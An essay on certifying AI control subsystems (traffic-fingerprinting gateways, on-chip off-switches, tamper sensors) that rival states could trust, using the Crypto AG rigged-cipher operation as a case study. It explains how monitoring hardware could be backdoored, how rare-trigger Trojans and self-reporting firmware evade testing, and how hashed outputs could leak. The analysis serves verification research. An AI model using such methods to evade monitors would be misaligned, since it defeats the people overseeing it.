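# Compromised neutral security vendors and certifiers: lessons for AI control systems that rival states could trust

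## What a state relies on when it accepts a security certificate

A security certificate is a formal statement that a product meets a written list of security requirements. Usually, a test laboratory (the evaluator) examines the product, and a certification body, often a government agency, reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. Under mutual recognition arrangements, governments accept one another's certificates, so a ministry can buy equipment that a foreign laboratory tested and a foreign agency approved.

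States that agreed to limit frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, would rely much more heavily on security certificates. They would need control subsystems, which are components that monitor, limit, log or shut down a frontier AI system or the chips it runs on. Each state would have to consider that the supplier or certifier might work for the other side and might have built in a backdoor, a deliberately hidden weakness or function that gives someone access or control the user has not agreed to. The worry has a precedent in Crypto AG, a Swiss firm that sold cipher machines to governments around the world while two foreign intelligence services secretly owned it.

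### A box on the data-centre link

One proposed control subsystem is a gateway that fingerprints all the traffic entering and leaving an AI data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies it in some detail, but the design still needs testing in hardware. The prover is the party whose data centre carries the gateway, and the verifier is the party that checks whether the prover keeps the agreement. In a treaty between two AI powers, each would be both prover and verifier.

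The box computes a hash of every batch of packets that passes through it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data change and that nobody can use to reconstruct the data. The verifier receives only the hashes, while the prover keeps the traffic. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the prover must bring the matching traffic to a secure facility, where computers re-run the declared work and check that it reproduces the fingerprint. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of hitting at least one false record.

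A hash hides data only if an outsider cannot guess the data. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of typically about 200,000. If the box hashed each token separately in a standard wrapper, the verifier could hash the whole vocabulary in advance and look up each hash to read the prover's output. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could recover any plausible sequence of fewer than about seven tokens within a month. Because the number of tokens hashed together determines whether the verifier can spy on the prover, they recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing packets in larger groups.

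A digital signature depends on a pair of keys. The owner signs a message with a private key, which stays secret, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key produced the signature and that nobody has altered the message since. Firmware is the software stored inside a device that starts it and runs its hardware. Makers can usually replace it after sale by sending out a signed update. Whether a signed message or update can be trusted depends on who holds the private key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a chip that signs reports of its own location. Someone who extracts the key can make the chip appear to be anywhere.

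### Two opposite fears

The verifier fears that the gateway will hide violations. A corrupted gateway could let certain packets through without hashing them, or replace the hashes of a secret job with those of a permitted one.

The prover, conversely, has to worry that the gateway could leak its secrets or disrupt its work. The gateway usually handles traffic after decryption, so a malicious one could read customers' requests and the model's answers and leak them through small variations in the timing of the hashes it sends. All traffic also passes through it, so a hidden command could cut the data centre off. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns that without strong precautions, network taps and sensors could carry hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that a well-resourced attacker might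 compromise monitoring hardware and extract sensitive information. Even a device that has not been compromised can reveal too much. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that basic facts such as a facility's location or computing capacity may expose other strategic information.

A supplier that reassures one party tends to alarm the other. If the verifier's own engineers build the device, the verifier has unilateral trust, the field's term for trust in equipment a party made or controls itself, but the prover has a foreign device in its server hall. A certificate for a shared device would have to satisfy both parties. Experts disagree widely on whether hardware can do this between states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board collected estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

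### The other control subsystems

The balance between the two fears depends on the type of component. A hardware security module is a small circuit or separate device that only guards private keys and uses them for security tasks. Its narrow job makes it easier to check than a general processor, so the security experts Baker and colleagues interviewed often favoured it. A backdoor in the module might be as simple as a second copy of the keys. Leading AI chips do not include such a module.

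An on-chip limiter restricts what an AI chip can do. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a version in which many security blocks spread across the chip check the signature on a licence before the chip can run. A fresh random number stops anyone from reusing an old licence. This is the most alarming component for the prover, because whoever signs the licences can stop the data centre. Requiring several parties to approve any shutdown would reduce this risk.

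Tamper sensors detect attempts to open or alter equipment. Some only record the attempt, but Scher and Thiergart mention an enclosure that destroys the chip inside when it detects tampering. A cheating prover could exploit a way to silence a sensor on command, and a hostile verifier could exploit a way to set it off. The audit computer receives the confidential evidence, runs the checks and passes only a result to the verifier. It handles more secrets than any other component and also controls what the verifier learns.

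A state that accepts a security certificate may also be relying on simple measuring instruments. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines whether electricity use can reveal hidden computation. It assumes that the verifier trusts the meter and that nobody can forge its readings. This is sensible for isolating one technical question, but it leaves out the meter's supplier, the very party a rival state would worry about.

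### From specification to updates

Two states could certify the gateway under the Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of information technology. Someone could corrupt the device at almost any point on its way to the server hall, and the certificate would cover some of those points much better than others.

A state relies first on the specification, which can be sabotaged without a hidden circuit. For ordinary network devices, the group that writes the shared requirements, ND iTC (2025), draws its members from industry, government agencies, test laboratories and universities. A participant in a similar group who wanted to read the prover's traffic could argue, on grounds of precision, for hashing every packet separately. The finished box would then leak by design, and a certificate stating that it met its requirements would be accurate. Evaluators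 check the requirements documents against the criteria in CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 15408-3:2023* (2023), but a document that is consistent and looks complete can still contain a harmful choice. Work on specifications for AI equipment has barely begun. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Hardware AI Governance Lab* expected to release its first design profile in late 2026.

Design gives an insider the best opportunity to add a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to a chip during its design or manufacture. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US standards agency NIST, divides a chip's life into eight stages and finds that Trojan circuits can enter at three: design, the integration of ready-made blocks from other companies, and manufacture. It rates the threat at 10 when insiders at all the relevant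 stages collude, 8 when the manufacturer is not involved, and 6 when the designer is not involved. (The scale is only a ranking, so the gaps between the numbers carry no meaning.) The designer matters most because the designer knows the circuit well enough to choose a trigger that ordinary use will almost never produce. The certificate covers design in more depth at higher assurance levels, where the laboratory sees more of the internal documents. Even so, *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) notes that weaknesses from before fabrication can go undetected until the chip is in service, and that much of the checking is still slow manual work.

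An insider at the factory has to squeeze extra circuitry into a finished layout, which makes the addition easier to find. Cankaya and colleagues would build the gateway from field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits the user configures after manufacture, so that a factory cannot easily know which circuit to attack. The laboratory examines a design and a few samples. The parties have to infer from the factory's procedures that the other boxes match those samples, unless they take some apart to check.

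The main danger during evaluation is that a laboratory under pressure from its own government could find a weakness and leave it out of its report. FMV is the Swedish defence agency that runs the national certification scheme, and its *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment* tells evaluators to search databases of known vulnerabilities for every identifiable component. This is good practice for catching old mistakes, but even an honest laboratory will not find a backdoor in these databases if only its maker knows about it.

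The certification body then reviews the laboratory's report. Without touching the device, its officials could approve a weakness that their country's intelligence service wants to use, or pass on what they learned during the review. The certificate does not protect against either, because it is a statement by the same body.

Before shipping, the maker loads an identity and a private key into each device, and anyone involved could keep a copy of the key. Semiconductor Engineering's *Infusing Trust Into The Supply Chain* explains how the buyer can check on arrival that a recognised maker signed the device's identity and that the device holds the matching private key. The industry association SEMI cautions that the identity may still match after someone has tampered with the hardware in transit, and that taking a chip apart to inspect it can take months. A Common Criteria evaluation can cover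 the maker's delivery procedures, but not what happened to a particular crate.

Installation involves the prover's own technicians, who could run a cable around the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme works only if the gateway is the only connection out of the building. A certificate likewise presupposes that the device is properly installed and guarded. Inspectors can check the cabling, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable today, but inspection is labour-intensive and does not provide continuous monitoring.

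The certificate applies to a particular version, but whoever holds the key for signing firmware can issue an update that the laboratory never saw. Baker and colleagues consider the case in which an untrusted designer abuses its usual authority to sign updates, and they conclude that the verifier would need a secure way to revoke the key. Banning updates altogether would leave known mistakes in the device for good.

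### Why passing tests is not enough

A device with an accidental flaw may behave identically to one with a deliberate backdoor. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes the ÆPIC Leak, in which an error in a processor's built-in code left part of a private register uncleared. An attacker using software alone could extract secrets from running programs and forge the processor's signed statements about itself. As far as anyone knows, the error was accidental, but a spy agency would have wanted a backdoor with the same effect.

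Evaluation is mainly a test of competence. The laboratory checks whether the engineers understood the threats, documented their work and fixed the weaknesses a skilled attacker would look for. This does not establish whom those engineers would obey, so a careful, well-funded supplier with a hostile owner might pass with better marks than an honest one. A valid signature does not establish loyalty either. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* observes that nothing in the protocols for protected areas of a processor would stop a manufacturer and a spy agency from jointly issuing valid statements, with the manufacturer's genuine signature, for a fake machine.

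More testing does little to reveal a Trojan with a rare trigger. For example, a hidden circuit in the gateway could stop the hashing whenever a particular 128-bit number appears in the traffic. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ such numbers, so a laboratory that tried a billion random ones every second for a year would have roughly one chance in 10²² of setting the circuit off. Random sampling worked well against false records, as discussed earlier, because a prover running a large secret job has to falsify many records without knowing which ones the verifier will pick. But the attacker picks a Trojan's trigger, and can wait until the laboratory has finished testing before using it.

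The alternative is to inspect the device itself. Engineers can strip a chip layer by layer and compare it with its design under an electron microscope, but this destroys the chip, so they can check only samples. They would also have to establish that the design itself is clean. Baker and colleagues point out that firmware takes part in reporting its own contents, so a malicious version may report that all is well. Some Trojans leave almost nothing to see. The working draft *a system overview for near term low trust ии compute* cites one that researchers made by changing the distribution of dopants, the impurities that set how a transistor behaves, without adding components or changing the layout. One commenter replied that statistical analysis of the chip's random numbers would expose this attack. That is probably right, but the examiner would have to think of running that analysis. The draft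 also quotes a review of arms-control electronics that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities".

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that no single technique gives enough protection in chip production, and proposes layers of checks, with the strictest reserved for the most critical chips. Because of this difficulty, Cankaya and colleagues designed the gateway so that neither state has to trust a processor the other supplied.

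## Crypto AG: a Swiss supplier secretly owned by two intelligence services

From 1970, the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly owned Crypto AG, a company near the Swiss town of Zug that sold cipher machines to governments. These machines scramble messages so that only someone with the right key can read them, and most customers used them for diplomatic and military traffic. Crypto AG was a neutral vendor, a supplier that buyers trust because its home country or ownership appears to favour none of their rivals. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government, designed ciphers for the company that the NSA itself could break. The operation was codenamed Thesaurus and later Rubicon.

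Most of the inside story comes from two leaked documents, a 96-page CIA history from 2004 and an oral history that German intelligence officials compiled in 2008. Reporters from the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF obtained them and published their findings in February 2020. The Daily Herald's reprint of the Post's article, *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, explains that the source let the reporters read everything but publish only excerpts. US and German officials did not dispute that the documents were genuine. Kornbluh (2020), in *The CIA rigged foreign spy devices for years*, urged the CIA to declassify its history now that the operation was public.

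The people who wrote the leaked documents were celebrating a success, which is a reason to be careful with their numbers. But Dover and Aldrich point out in *Cryptography and the Global South* that the BND compiled its version because it thought the American one inaccurate, so the points on which the two agree deserve some weight. Independent evidence includes censored letters between the company's founder and a US codebreaker, which the NSA has released, minutes of a 1975 meeting that name an NSA employee, which the Baltimore Sun obtained, and former engineers' accounts of what they saw. But the details of the purchase and the figures for how many messages the NSA could read depend almost entirely on the leak.

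### From a handshake to ownership

Boris Hagelin, a Russian-born Swedish engineer, grew rich during the Second World War, when the US Army adopted his portable M-209 cipher machine. In the early 1950s he moved his business to Switzerland and developed the CX-52, whose wheels advanced irregularly. The irregular movement defeated the methods US codebreakers had used on his earlier machines.

Over dinner in Washington in 1951, William Friedman, the leading US cryptologist and an old friend of Hagelin's, proposed a deal. Hagelin would sell his best machines only to countries that Washington approved and sell older, weaker models to the rest. The United States would pay him up to $700,000 for lost sales. The Americans could also threaten to flood the market with surplus M-209s. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* reports that a committee of US officials turned down Friedman's first two proposals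 because it did not trust Hagelin, and that nobody put the later understanding in writing. Hagelin mostly kept to it, but in 1957, with unsold CX machines piling up, he secretly sold 347 of them to countries that Washington had not approved.

The CIA put the bargain in writing in November 1960 as a licensing agreement. Hagelin could sell anything to Switzerland, Sweden and NATO members, while a chart listed what everyone else could buy. Crypto Museum puts his compensation at $600,000 plus $75,000 a year, and the Daily Herald at $855,000 plus $70,000 a year. The agreement also covered machines he had already sold. He persuaded Brazil to swap a model that is unbreakable when operators use it properly for what codebreakers called "readable" machines, whose messages they could decrypt.

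Until the mid-1960s, the CIA did no more than keep good machines away from certain customers. Crypto AG then had to move from mechanical wheels to electronics, in which its engineers had almost no experience. The NSA designed the cipher for the company's first electronic machine, the H-460. From then on, the agencies could sell a customer a new machine that looked better than the old one but produced messages that were easier for them to read.

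By the late 1960s Hagelin was nearing 80, and French intelligence had offered to buy the company jointly with the Germans. The Americans agreed to join the Germans on condition that the Germans exclude the French. According to *Operation Rubicon* (Dobson, 2020), the German technology company Siemens was to be the official owner, but it withdrew and the German government took its place. The BND and the CIA bought the company in June 1970. Crypto Museum puts the price at about $7 million, and the Daily Herald puts it at $5.75 million.

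The CIA and the BND hid their purchase behind a chain of intermediaries. Hagelin already held Crypto AG through a Liechtenstein entity he had set up to reduce his taxes. Whoever physically held the entity's ownership papers owned it, and a Liechtenstein law firm, Marxer and Goop, acted as the nominal owner. In June 1970 the papers passed to a German trustee company, then to West Germany's federal property administration, and finally to the BND, which transferred half of the shares to the CIA on 12 June. The law firm thought the trustee was the owner, the trustee thought the property administration was, and neither knew about the CIA. Siemens, which continued to advise Crypto AG, was ready to pose as the owner if anyone asked too many questions.

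A customer who persuaded the lawyers to talk would therefore have learned only the trustee's name. Crypto AG's chief executive even used this secrecy as a defence, arguing in a press statement around 2000 that the company's Liechtenstein holding made outside involvement impossible.

Only one member of the company's new board, the manager Sture Nyberg, knew about the CIA's involvement. The Germans influenced designs through an advisory board that Siemens supplied. The NSA sent its experts through a front company, Intercom Associates, which worked either directly with Crypto AG or with Motorola, a US electronics company that developed some of the products.

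The BND left in 1994, and the CIA bought its half of the company for about $17 million. The BND feared exposure after Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman, Hans Bühler, and a reunited Germany was increasingly uncomfortable about reading its European partners' messages. The CIA promised to keep sharing the intelligence, and its historians maintain that it did, but BND sources told Crypto Museum that the Americans altered some of the ciphers and the Germans could no longer read them. The company's chief mathematician had seen joint ownership as a way for the two services to keep each other honest. It may have done that, but it did not protect the customers.

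In 2018 the owners split the business, selling the Swiss part to managers and the international part to Andreas Linde, a Swedish entrepreneur. Linde told reporters that he had never learned who the shareholders were. He had heard the rumours but was reassured that foreign governments were still customers. He assumed that they had tested the products thoroughly, though any of them could have made the same assumption about the others.

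### How the rigging worked

Crypto AG made at least two versions of its products: a secure one for approved governments and, for the rest, one whose messages the intelligence services could read. The approved governments originally included all of NATO, but the NSA later removed Spain, Greece, Italy and Turkey, among others, over German objections.

The simplest method needed no change to the machine. The CX-52 was strong or weak depending on how its operators set it up, and some settings made its pattern repeat after a short time. In 1963 the NSA and the CIA agreed to rewrite the instruction manuals so that different customers would get different guidance on secure operation. A customer could therefore weaken a sound machine by following the instructions, and taking the machine apart would not have revealed the problem.

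The agencies then began to alter the ciphers themselves. In 1965 Peter Jenks, an NSA cryptologist, fixed the CX-52's most obvious weakness, its short cycle. The new version's cycle was much longer, but its wheels moved in a way that the NSA could predict. Crypto AG advertised it as more secure, and customers ordered it in large numbers. Jenks then applied the same idea to electronic circuits.

An electronic cipher machine of this kind produces a long stream of random-looking bits (ones and zeros) and adds it to the message. A second machine with the same key produces the same stream and removes it. A shift register, a simple circuit for making such a stream, is a row of cells that each hold one bit. At every step, the leftmost bit leaves the row as output, the other bits move one place to the left, and the circuit fills the empty cell on the right with a 1 if two chosen cells differ or a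 0 if they match.

Suppose a circuit has four cells, which start as 1000, and it compares the first two. At each step it outputs the first bit, shifts the others left, and fills the last cell with 1 if the two compared bits were different or 0 if they were the same. The first output is 1 and the row becomes 0001. The next output is 0 and the row becomes 0010. The full stream is 100010011010111, which repeats after 15 bits, the maximum for four cells. If an engineer moves one wire so that the circuit compares the first and third cells instead, the stream becomes 100010 and repeats after only six bits. The two streams agree for their first six bits, so someone who looked only briefly at the output could not tell them apart.

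When the stream repeats, an operator ends up scrambling two pieces of text with the same stretch of it. A codebreaker can then subtract one scrambled text from the other, which cancels out the stream and leaves a mixture of two ordinary texts. The regularities of language help to separate them. Real machines combined several longer registers, so their cycles were far too long to see by eye. According to the Daily Herald, Jenks realized that a clever designer could make a circuit that appeared to produce random characters endlessly but repeated often enough for the NSA's computers to find the pattern.

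Even a long cycle does not make a cipher secure. The 15-bit stream above contains eight ones and seven zeros, so it would pass a test for balance, but anyone who knows the wiring and four bits in a row can calculate the rest. A codebreaker can get those four bits with a known-plaintext attack, which involves guessing part of the message, such as a standard greeting. If the guess is 0110 and the scrambled version is 1110, the stream must have been 1000. Designers add more complicated steps to defend against this attack, and the designer of a rigged cipher has to leave a shortcut that outsiders will overlook.

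Using shift registers was not suspicious in itself. Crypto Museum notes that several rival manufacturers also built their ciphers from them, including Gretag, a Swiss company that refused to cooperate with the agencies. The weakness was in the details of the design, which are still not public for the H-460. In *H-460*, Crypto Museum asks readers for a description of the circuit, although it owns one of the machines. The hand-routed wires on the cipher board are difficult to trace.

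Crypto Museum knows of only one Crypto AG product, a voice encryptor, that hid its secret keys in the messages it sent, though some early press reports claimed that the machines did this generally. For the others, the NSA still had to intercept the messages and do the calculations, but the weakened ciphers sometimes cut that work from months to seconds. A weakened cipher was harder to find than a hidden transmitter because the machine did exactly what its design specified, as would the AI data-centre gateway with a sabotaged specification.

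By about 1980 the two services had written down what they wanted from a rigged cipher. According to the BND history, it had to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and, if someone found the weakness, easy to pass off as a mistake.

### Complaints and replacement ciphers

In 1976 two customers, Italy and Egypt, discovered that the H-460's cipher was flawed and demanded an explanation. The chief executive, Heinz Wagner, calmed them down and had the machines returned to the factory, where engineers installed a new cipher from the NSA. Each country received its own variant, which stopped it from decrypting its neighbours' messages. The new ciphers were stronger, but the NSA could still break them with much more computing power.

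Cuban intelligence could probably also read at least some H-460 traffic from 1984, according to Crypto Museum. In 1988, the Cubans shared their analysis of the cipher with the East German secret police.

In 1978 Egypt also complained about the T-450, which Crypto Museum's *T-450* describes as an online teleprinter version of the H-460. This time the NSA had designed a fix whose traffic it could still read, but Jürg Spörndli, a Crypto AG engineer who did not know who owned the company, had designed one that the NSA could not break. After an internal dispute, Egypt received the NSA's version. Crypto Museum's *Crypto AG* reports that Spörndli's manager told him several times to replace his own cipher with a clearly weaker one.

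The owners did not always control which ciphers Crypto AG's customers received. Late that year Yugoslavia showed two Crypto AG employees how it had broken another of the company's products. Two NSA experts flew to Frankfurt with a suitable replacement cipher, but Crypto AG's engineers had already supplied one of their own. Peter Frutiger, the head of research, had repaired Syria's machines so well that the NSA could no longer read their messages, and Wagner dismissed him in 1977. Frutiger said in 2020 that he had known about the operation all along and had left for reasons of conscience. The NSA had opposed the dismissal because a resentful former employee was more dangerous to the secret than one still at the company.

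Wagner then hired Mengia Caflisch, an electrical engineer whom NSA officials considered "too bright to remain unwitting". She and Spörndli tested the company's products, and she designed a cipher for a new machine, the HC-740, that was strong enough to alarm the NSA. The factory had made 50 of the machines before anyone noticed. The company sold those to banks and gave the rest a cipher the intelligence services could read.

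In February 1979, Spörndli found that he could break the HC-500 series' cipher with a known-plaintext attack that needed only 100 characters. The series was by then Crypto AG's main product line, with more than 1,700 machines sold. Crypto Museum's *Hagelin HC-520*, about the portable model, notes that the NSA had expected the cipher to last at least 20 years. The agency quickly designed a replacement that resisted this attack. It came on three memory chips, which a skilled engineer had to solder into each portable machine.

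In June the Argentine navy found the same weakness and summoned Wagner to Buenos Aires. Because Spörndli had already found it, Wagner could offer the NSA's replacement immediately. The Argentines accepted it, but they also wanted help attacking their neighbours' messages and a promise that Crypto AG would not tell those neighbours about the flaw.

The pattern was much the same each time. The customer reported a particular attack, and the company supplied a cipher that resisted it. The customer could confirm that the attack now failed, and was probably reassured, but it had no comparable way to check for weaknesses it had not already found. A state that finds a flaw in an AI monitoring device would be in the same position if it had to accept a repair from the supplier it suspected. The complaints had some effect, since each replacement made the NSA work harder, but they also gave the agency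 a reason to install a new cipher of its own.

By the end of the 1970s the company struggled to explain to its engineers why it kept rejecting their better designs. Most of them thought the ciphers came from Siemens. Wagner once told a small group that the company was not entirely free to do what it wanted, and they took this to mean that the German government was restricting it. The owners decided they needed someone with enough academic standing to end the arguments.

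Swedish intelligence put forward Kjell-Ove Widman, a mathematics professor known for his work on ciphers. The BND and the CIA recruited him in Munich in 1979, and he became Crypto AG's scientific adviser, reporting directly to Wagner. About every six weeks, he secretly met NSA and German codebreakers to agree on new designs, which he then gave to the engineers as his own work. Previous research managers had struggled to lie about mathematics to people who understood it, but Widman could do it convincingly, and few of his colleagues felt able to challenge him.

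He was also good with customers. He admitted that the old ciphers were weak, explained that they dated from before his time and promised to fix them. In 1981 he replaced the HC-500 cipher. Crypto Museum reports that the main key grew from 10 letters to 20. With a 26-letter alphabet, this raises the number of possible keys from about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ to 2 × 10²⁸, far too many to try them all. The new cipher also resisted more advanced known-plaintext attacks. According to the leaked documents, however, the NSA could read it as easily as before, using a shortcut that did not depend on trying every key. The museum has found several machines in Argentina with the new cipher, which confirms that the company carried out the upgrade but not that the NSA could still break it.

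After losing the Falklands War in 1982, Argentina suspected that its Crypto AG machines had helped the British. Widman flew to Buenos Aires and conceded that the NSA had probably broken an old voice scrambler. He assured the Argentines that the HC-500 machines were unbreakable, and they went on buying them. When Chile threatened to switch to the US supplier Datotek, Widman told the Chileans that Datotek would never get an export licence, knowing that the NSA would make sure of it. He also promised them a cipher nobody else would have, and they stayed.

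Dover and Aldrich suggest that some of these customers knowingly accepted the risk of American eavesdropping. Argentina may have minded it less than Chilean eavesdropping, and Pakistan worried more about India than about the United States. This is plausible, and it fits the Argentine navy's interest in its neighbours. Dover and Aldrich also infer that competent Argentine cryptographers must have recognised the repairs as inadequate. That is harder to accept, because the repairs were designed to survive expert scrutiny and no Argentine document supports the inference.

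### How much the NSA could read

In 1977 the NSA could read about 57% of the cipher messages it intercepted. The CIA history estimates that without Crypto AG the figure would have been 29% or less, so about half of the messages the NSA could read depended on the operation. This roughly agrees with another figure in the documents, which attribute around 40% of the foreign government messages the NSA decoded at times in the 1980s to Crypto AG machines.

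Crypto Museum also gives rates by type of machine for around 1980:

| Machine | Share of messages the NSA could read |
|---|---|
| Older mechanical Hagelin machines | 82% |
| CX-52 | 50% |
| Electronic machines with NSA or German influence on the design | 96% |
| New machines from Gretag | 7% |

The most useful comparison is between the last two rows, where the NSA was attacking electronic machines from the same period. It did far better against the ones it had helped to design. A government that replaced its CX-52s with Crypto AG's electronic models would, on average, have roughly doubled the share of its messages that the NSA could read. The newer machines seemed obviously better, and demand for them increased the company's sales.

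All of these percentages come from the leaked documents, and nobody outside the agencies can check how they were calculated. The 29% is especially uncertain because it depends on guessing what the customers would have bought instead, and many might have chosen another supplier that the agencies influenced. The broad picture is still believable. Bobby Ray Inman, who directed the NSA during the Iran hostage crisis, told reporters that the agency could answer President Carter's questions about Tehran's reactions roughly 85% of the time, because Iran and its go-between, Algeria, both used Crypto AG machines.

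Crypto AG sold its machines to over sixty countries according to *Operation Rubicon*, by Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring, and to more than 120 according to the Daily Herald. The Soviet Union and China never bought them because they suspected that the company had ties to the West.

### Changing supplier

The agencies had prepared for suspicious customers going to a competitor. BND sources described a general policy of approaching any company that wanted to make cipher equipment. Companies that agreed to make it readable got help with their algorithms and export licences. The documents name Crypto AG, another Swiss company called Omnisec, and a third company that Crypto Museum does not identify as owned by the agencies. They list more than a dozen others as under control, including Siemens, Philips, Datotek and Rohde & Schwarz. Only Gretag and an Australian company, RanData, appear as independent.

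"Under control" probably covers very different arrangements. The owner of TeleSecurity Timmann, a small German company, offered his full cooperation, but the BND still planted an engineer there, who wrote the company's algorithms for several years. The case of Mils Electronic, in neutral Austria, is much less clear. Egypt switched to Mils after years of complaints about Crypto AG, and the documents describe Mils as controlled too. But most Mils equipment encrypted each message with a random key that was as long as the message and used only once. This encryption is unbreakable if the operators follow the rules. Crypto Museum does not know how the agencies could have weakened this equipment, and suspects the claim applies only to other Mils models.

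Turkey chose its encryption machine carefully and still received one whose messages the NSA could read. In the 1980s it wanted to protect its diplomatic messages with Aroflex, a secure machine that Philips had developed with Siemens for NATO. It turned down the civilian version, probably because it suspected that version was weak. The NSA wanted to keep its access to Turkey's messages, so it worked with Dutch intelligence and Philips to build a special model for Turkey that looked like a genuine Aroflex but was a modified version of the civilian machine. To detect the substitution, Turkey would have needed to check that the machines it received matched a genuine Aroflex, because evaluating a genuine one would not have revealed it.

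Independent suppliers also came under pressure. Crypto AG cut its prices to stop customers from moving to Gretag, and the operation spread damaging stories about Gretag's products. The NSA and the CIA repeatedly tried to buy Gretag. The US telephone company AT&T took it over in 1991, after a push from the CIA according to Crypto Museum. But Gretag had just sold the part the Americans most wanted, its unit for protecting payment messages between banks, to Omnisec, which the CIA already owned.

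A second supplier would have protected these customers only if different people controlled it, and customers had no reliable way to find out who did. Some governments gave up on foreign suppliers and made their own equipment. Saddam Hussein insisted on Iraqi production, and the NSA lost much of its access there. Egypt had university mathematicians working on its own ciphers as early as 1975, but it kept buying from abroad. After newspapers published more about the company in the mid-1990s, at least six countries cancelled or suspended their contracts with Crypto AG. Iran, whose suspicions had led to the salesman's arrest, started buying again almost immediately.

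## What Switzerland knew, and whether a neutral country protects customers

Iran held the Crypto AG salesman Hans Bühler for nine months on suspicion of spying before he returned to Switzerland in January 1993. The company dismissed him that spring, and journalists took up his case. The Swiss federal police tried to find out who owned Crypto AG and failed. Switzerland's foreign intelligence service knew who the owners were from autumn 1993, but it told the police that it had no indication of foreign services behind the company. It did not tell any minister the truth until 2019.

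Most of this came to light in *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the delegation of six members of parliament that oversees the Swiss intelligence services, known by its German abbreviation, GPDel. GPDel questioned 32 current and former officials and read operational files that the intelligence service had kept in a converted wartime command post. The services had destroyed many other records, some of them unlawfully, so GPDel considers it lucky that these survived. Niklaus Oberholzer, a former federal judge, wrote a second report of about 90 pages, still secret, with the details that GPDel left out. GPDel also obtained the leaked CIA history and found that some of its details about Switzerland were wrong.

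### Investigations that ended without an answer

The police first heard about the foreign owners and the weakened export machines in 1977, from a former head of research at Crypto AG, evidently Peter Frutiger. They consulted the army's signals office, which advised getting hold of a suspect machine abroad. The office did not get access to one until 1982, and that machine belonged to a neighbouring state. A year later it reported that it could neither prove nor rule out tampering. The machine's circuit did not match the user manual, but careless documentation could also explain that.

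This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to settle such doubts by testing. The examiners worked for a technically capable state, had a machine to study and were following up an accusation from the man who had run the company's research. The police chief had already postponed a criminal investigation in 1980, and the signals office turned to checking the machines Switzerland itself used.

The Bühler affair led the police to investigate again in March 1994. They questioned Bühler again, along with 20 current and former employees, directors and advisers. Two people described manipulated machines, while the others had only heard rumours. The police found signs that the company offered two levels of encryption quality, but not enough evidence to open criminal proceedings. They traced the company's ownership as far as a Liechtenstein foundation with West German money in it.

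The justice ministry pressed Georg Stucky, a member of parliament who sat on Crypto AG's board, to help identify the owners. According to the CIA history and other files, the company's managers told Stucky the truth that spring. But he told GPDel in 2020 that he had not known he was working for a company owned by US intelligence. The police concluded in May 1995 that they could not identify the true owners. Two years later, at Crypto AG's request, they sent the company a letter summarising their fruitless investigation, which probably helped it reassure worried customers.

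GPDel found no sign that politicians had obstructed the police, and judged that the police had used every power available to them in the 1990s. Their investigation still did not reveal the company's owners, even though Switzerland was the company's home country.

### The service that knew

From autumn 1993 the foreign intelligence service knew about both the weak machines and the owners. It set out to break the weak ciphers itself and began collecting customer lists and technical information. In a March 1994 note on the Bühler affair, it withheld what it knew about the owners from the defence minister, Kaspar Villiger.

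The CIA history claims that Villiger heard about them from Stucky anyway. Villiger told GPDel that he had probably spoken to Stucky about the company but had no memory of learning who owned it. GPDel could not establish what the two men said. It was firmer about the false answer to the police, which put the service's own intelligence gathering and its good relations with the Americans ahead of law enforcement. GPDel held that only politicians could make that choice.

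In 2001 the service moved from the army to a civilian office. Its new director wanted to keep receiving the technical information, which was possible only because the US services agreed. The messages it decrypted came from the army's radio interception, which expanded to satellite links from 2000. GPDel knows of specific cases in which the decrypted messages greatly benefited the Swiss authorities and the army.

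At any one time, only the head of the service and one or two colleagues knew about the arrangement. In 2007 the service gave GPDel a fact sheet on cryptology. It said that many manufacturers deliberately built weaknesses into devices for certain customers, that the United States and some of its allies were behind this practice, and that countries such as Switzerland could benefit. It did not mention that Swiss companies were involved.

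A merger created the present intelligence service in 2010. Its first director received some information about Crypto AG that year and a fuller briefing in 2017, when he refused a written note on it. His successor, Jean-Philippe Gaudin, ordered a review in June 2019, shortly before the service heard that journalists were working on the story. He informed the defence minister, Viola Amherd, on 19 August.

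### Why the operation was lawful

GPDel concluded that the Swiss authorities share responsibility for what Crypto AG did, because the Americans had agreed to share the secret with the Swiss service. It reasoned that a service secretly collecting information about a company is spying on it, but once the company's owner agrees to share the secret, the service and the owner are cooperating. The Swiss service's leaders denied cooperating, and GPDel thought this gave them an excuse for not telling their superiors. GPDel considered it obvious that the Americans knew how much safer their operation was when the Swiss service knew about it.

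GPDel nevertheless found the cooperation lawful. From 2001 the government had to approve regular contacts with foreign services, and the US service involved was on the approved list from the start. Ministers had therefore authorised the relationship without knowing about its most sensitive part.

The current Intelligence Service Act, passed in 2015, allows the Swiss service to carry out joint activities with foreign services, commission private parties to collect information, and covertly gather information about events abroad. GPDel interprets these provisions together as allowing the Swiss service and a foreign service to jointly use a Swiss company to spy on other countries. The operation must be proportionate, meaning the value of the information must justify the risks.

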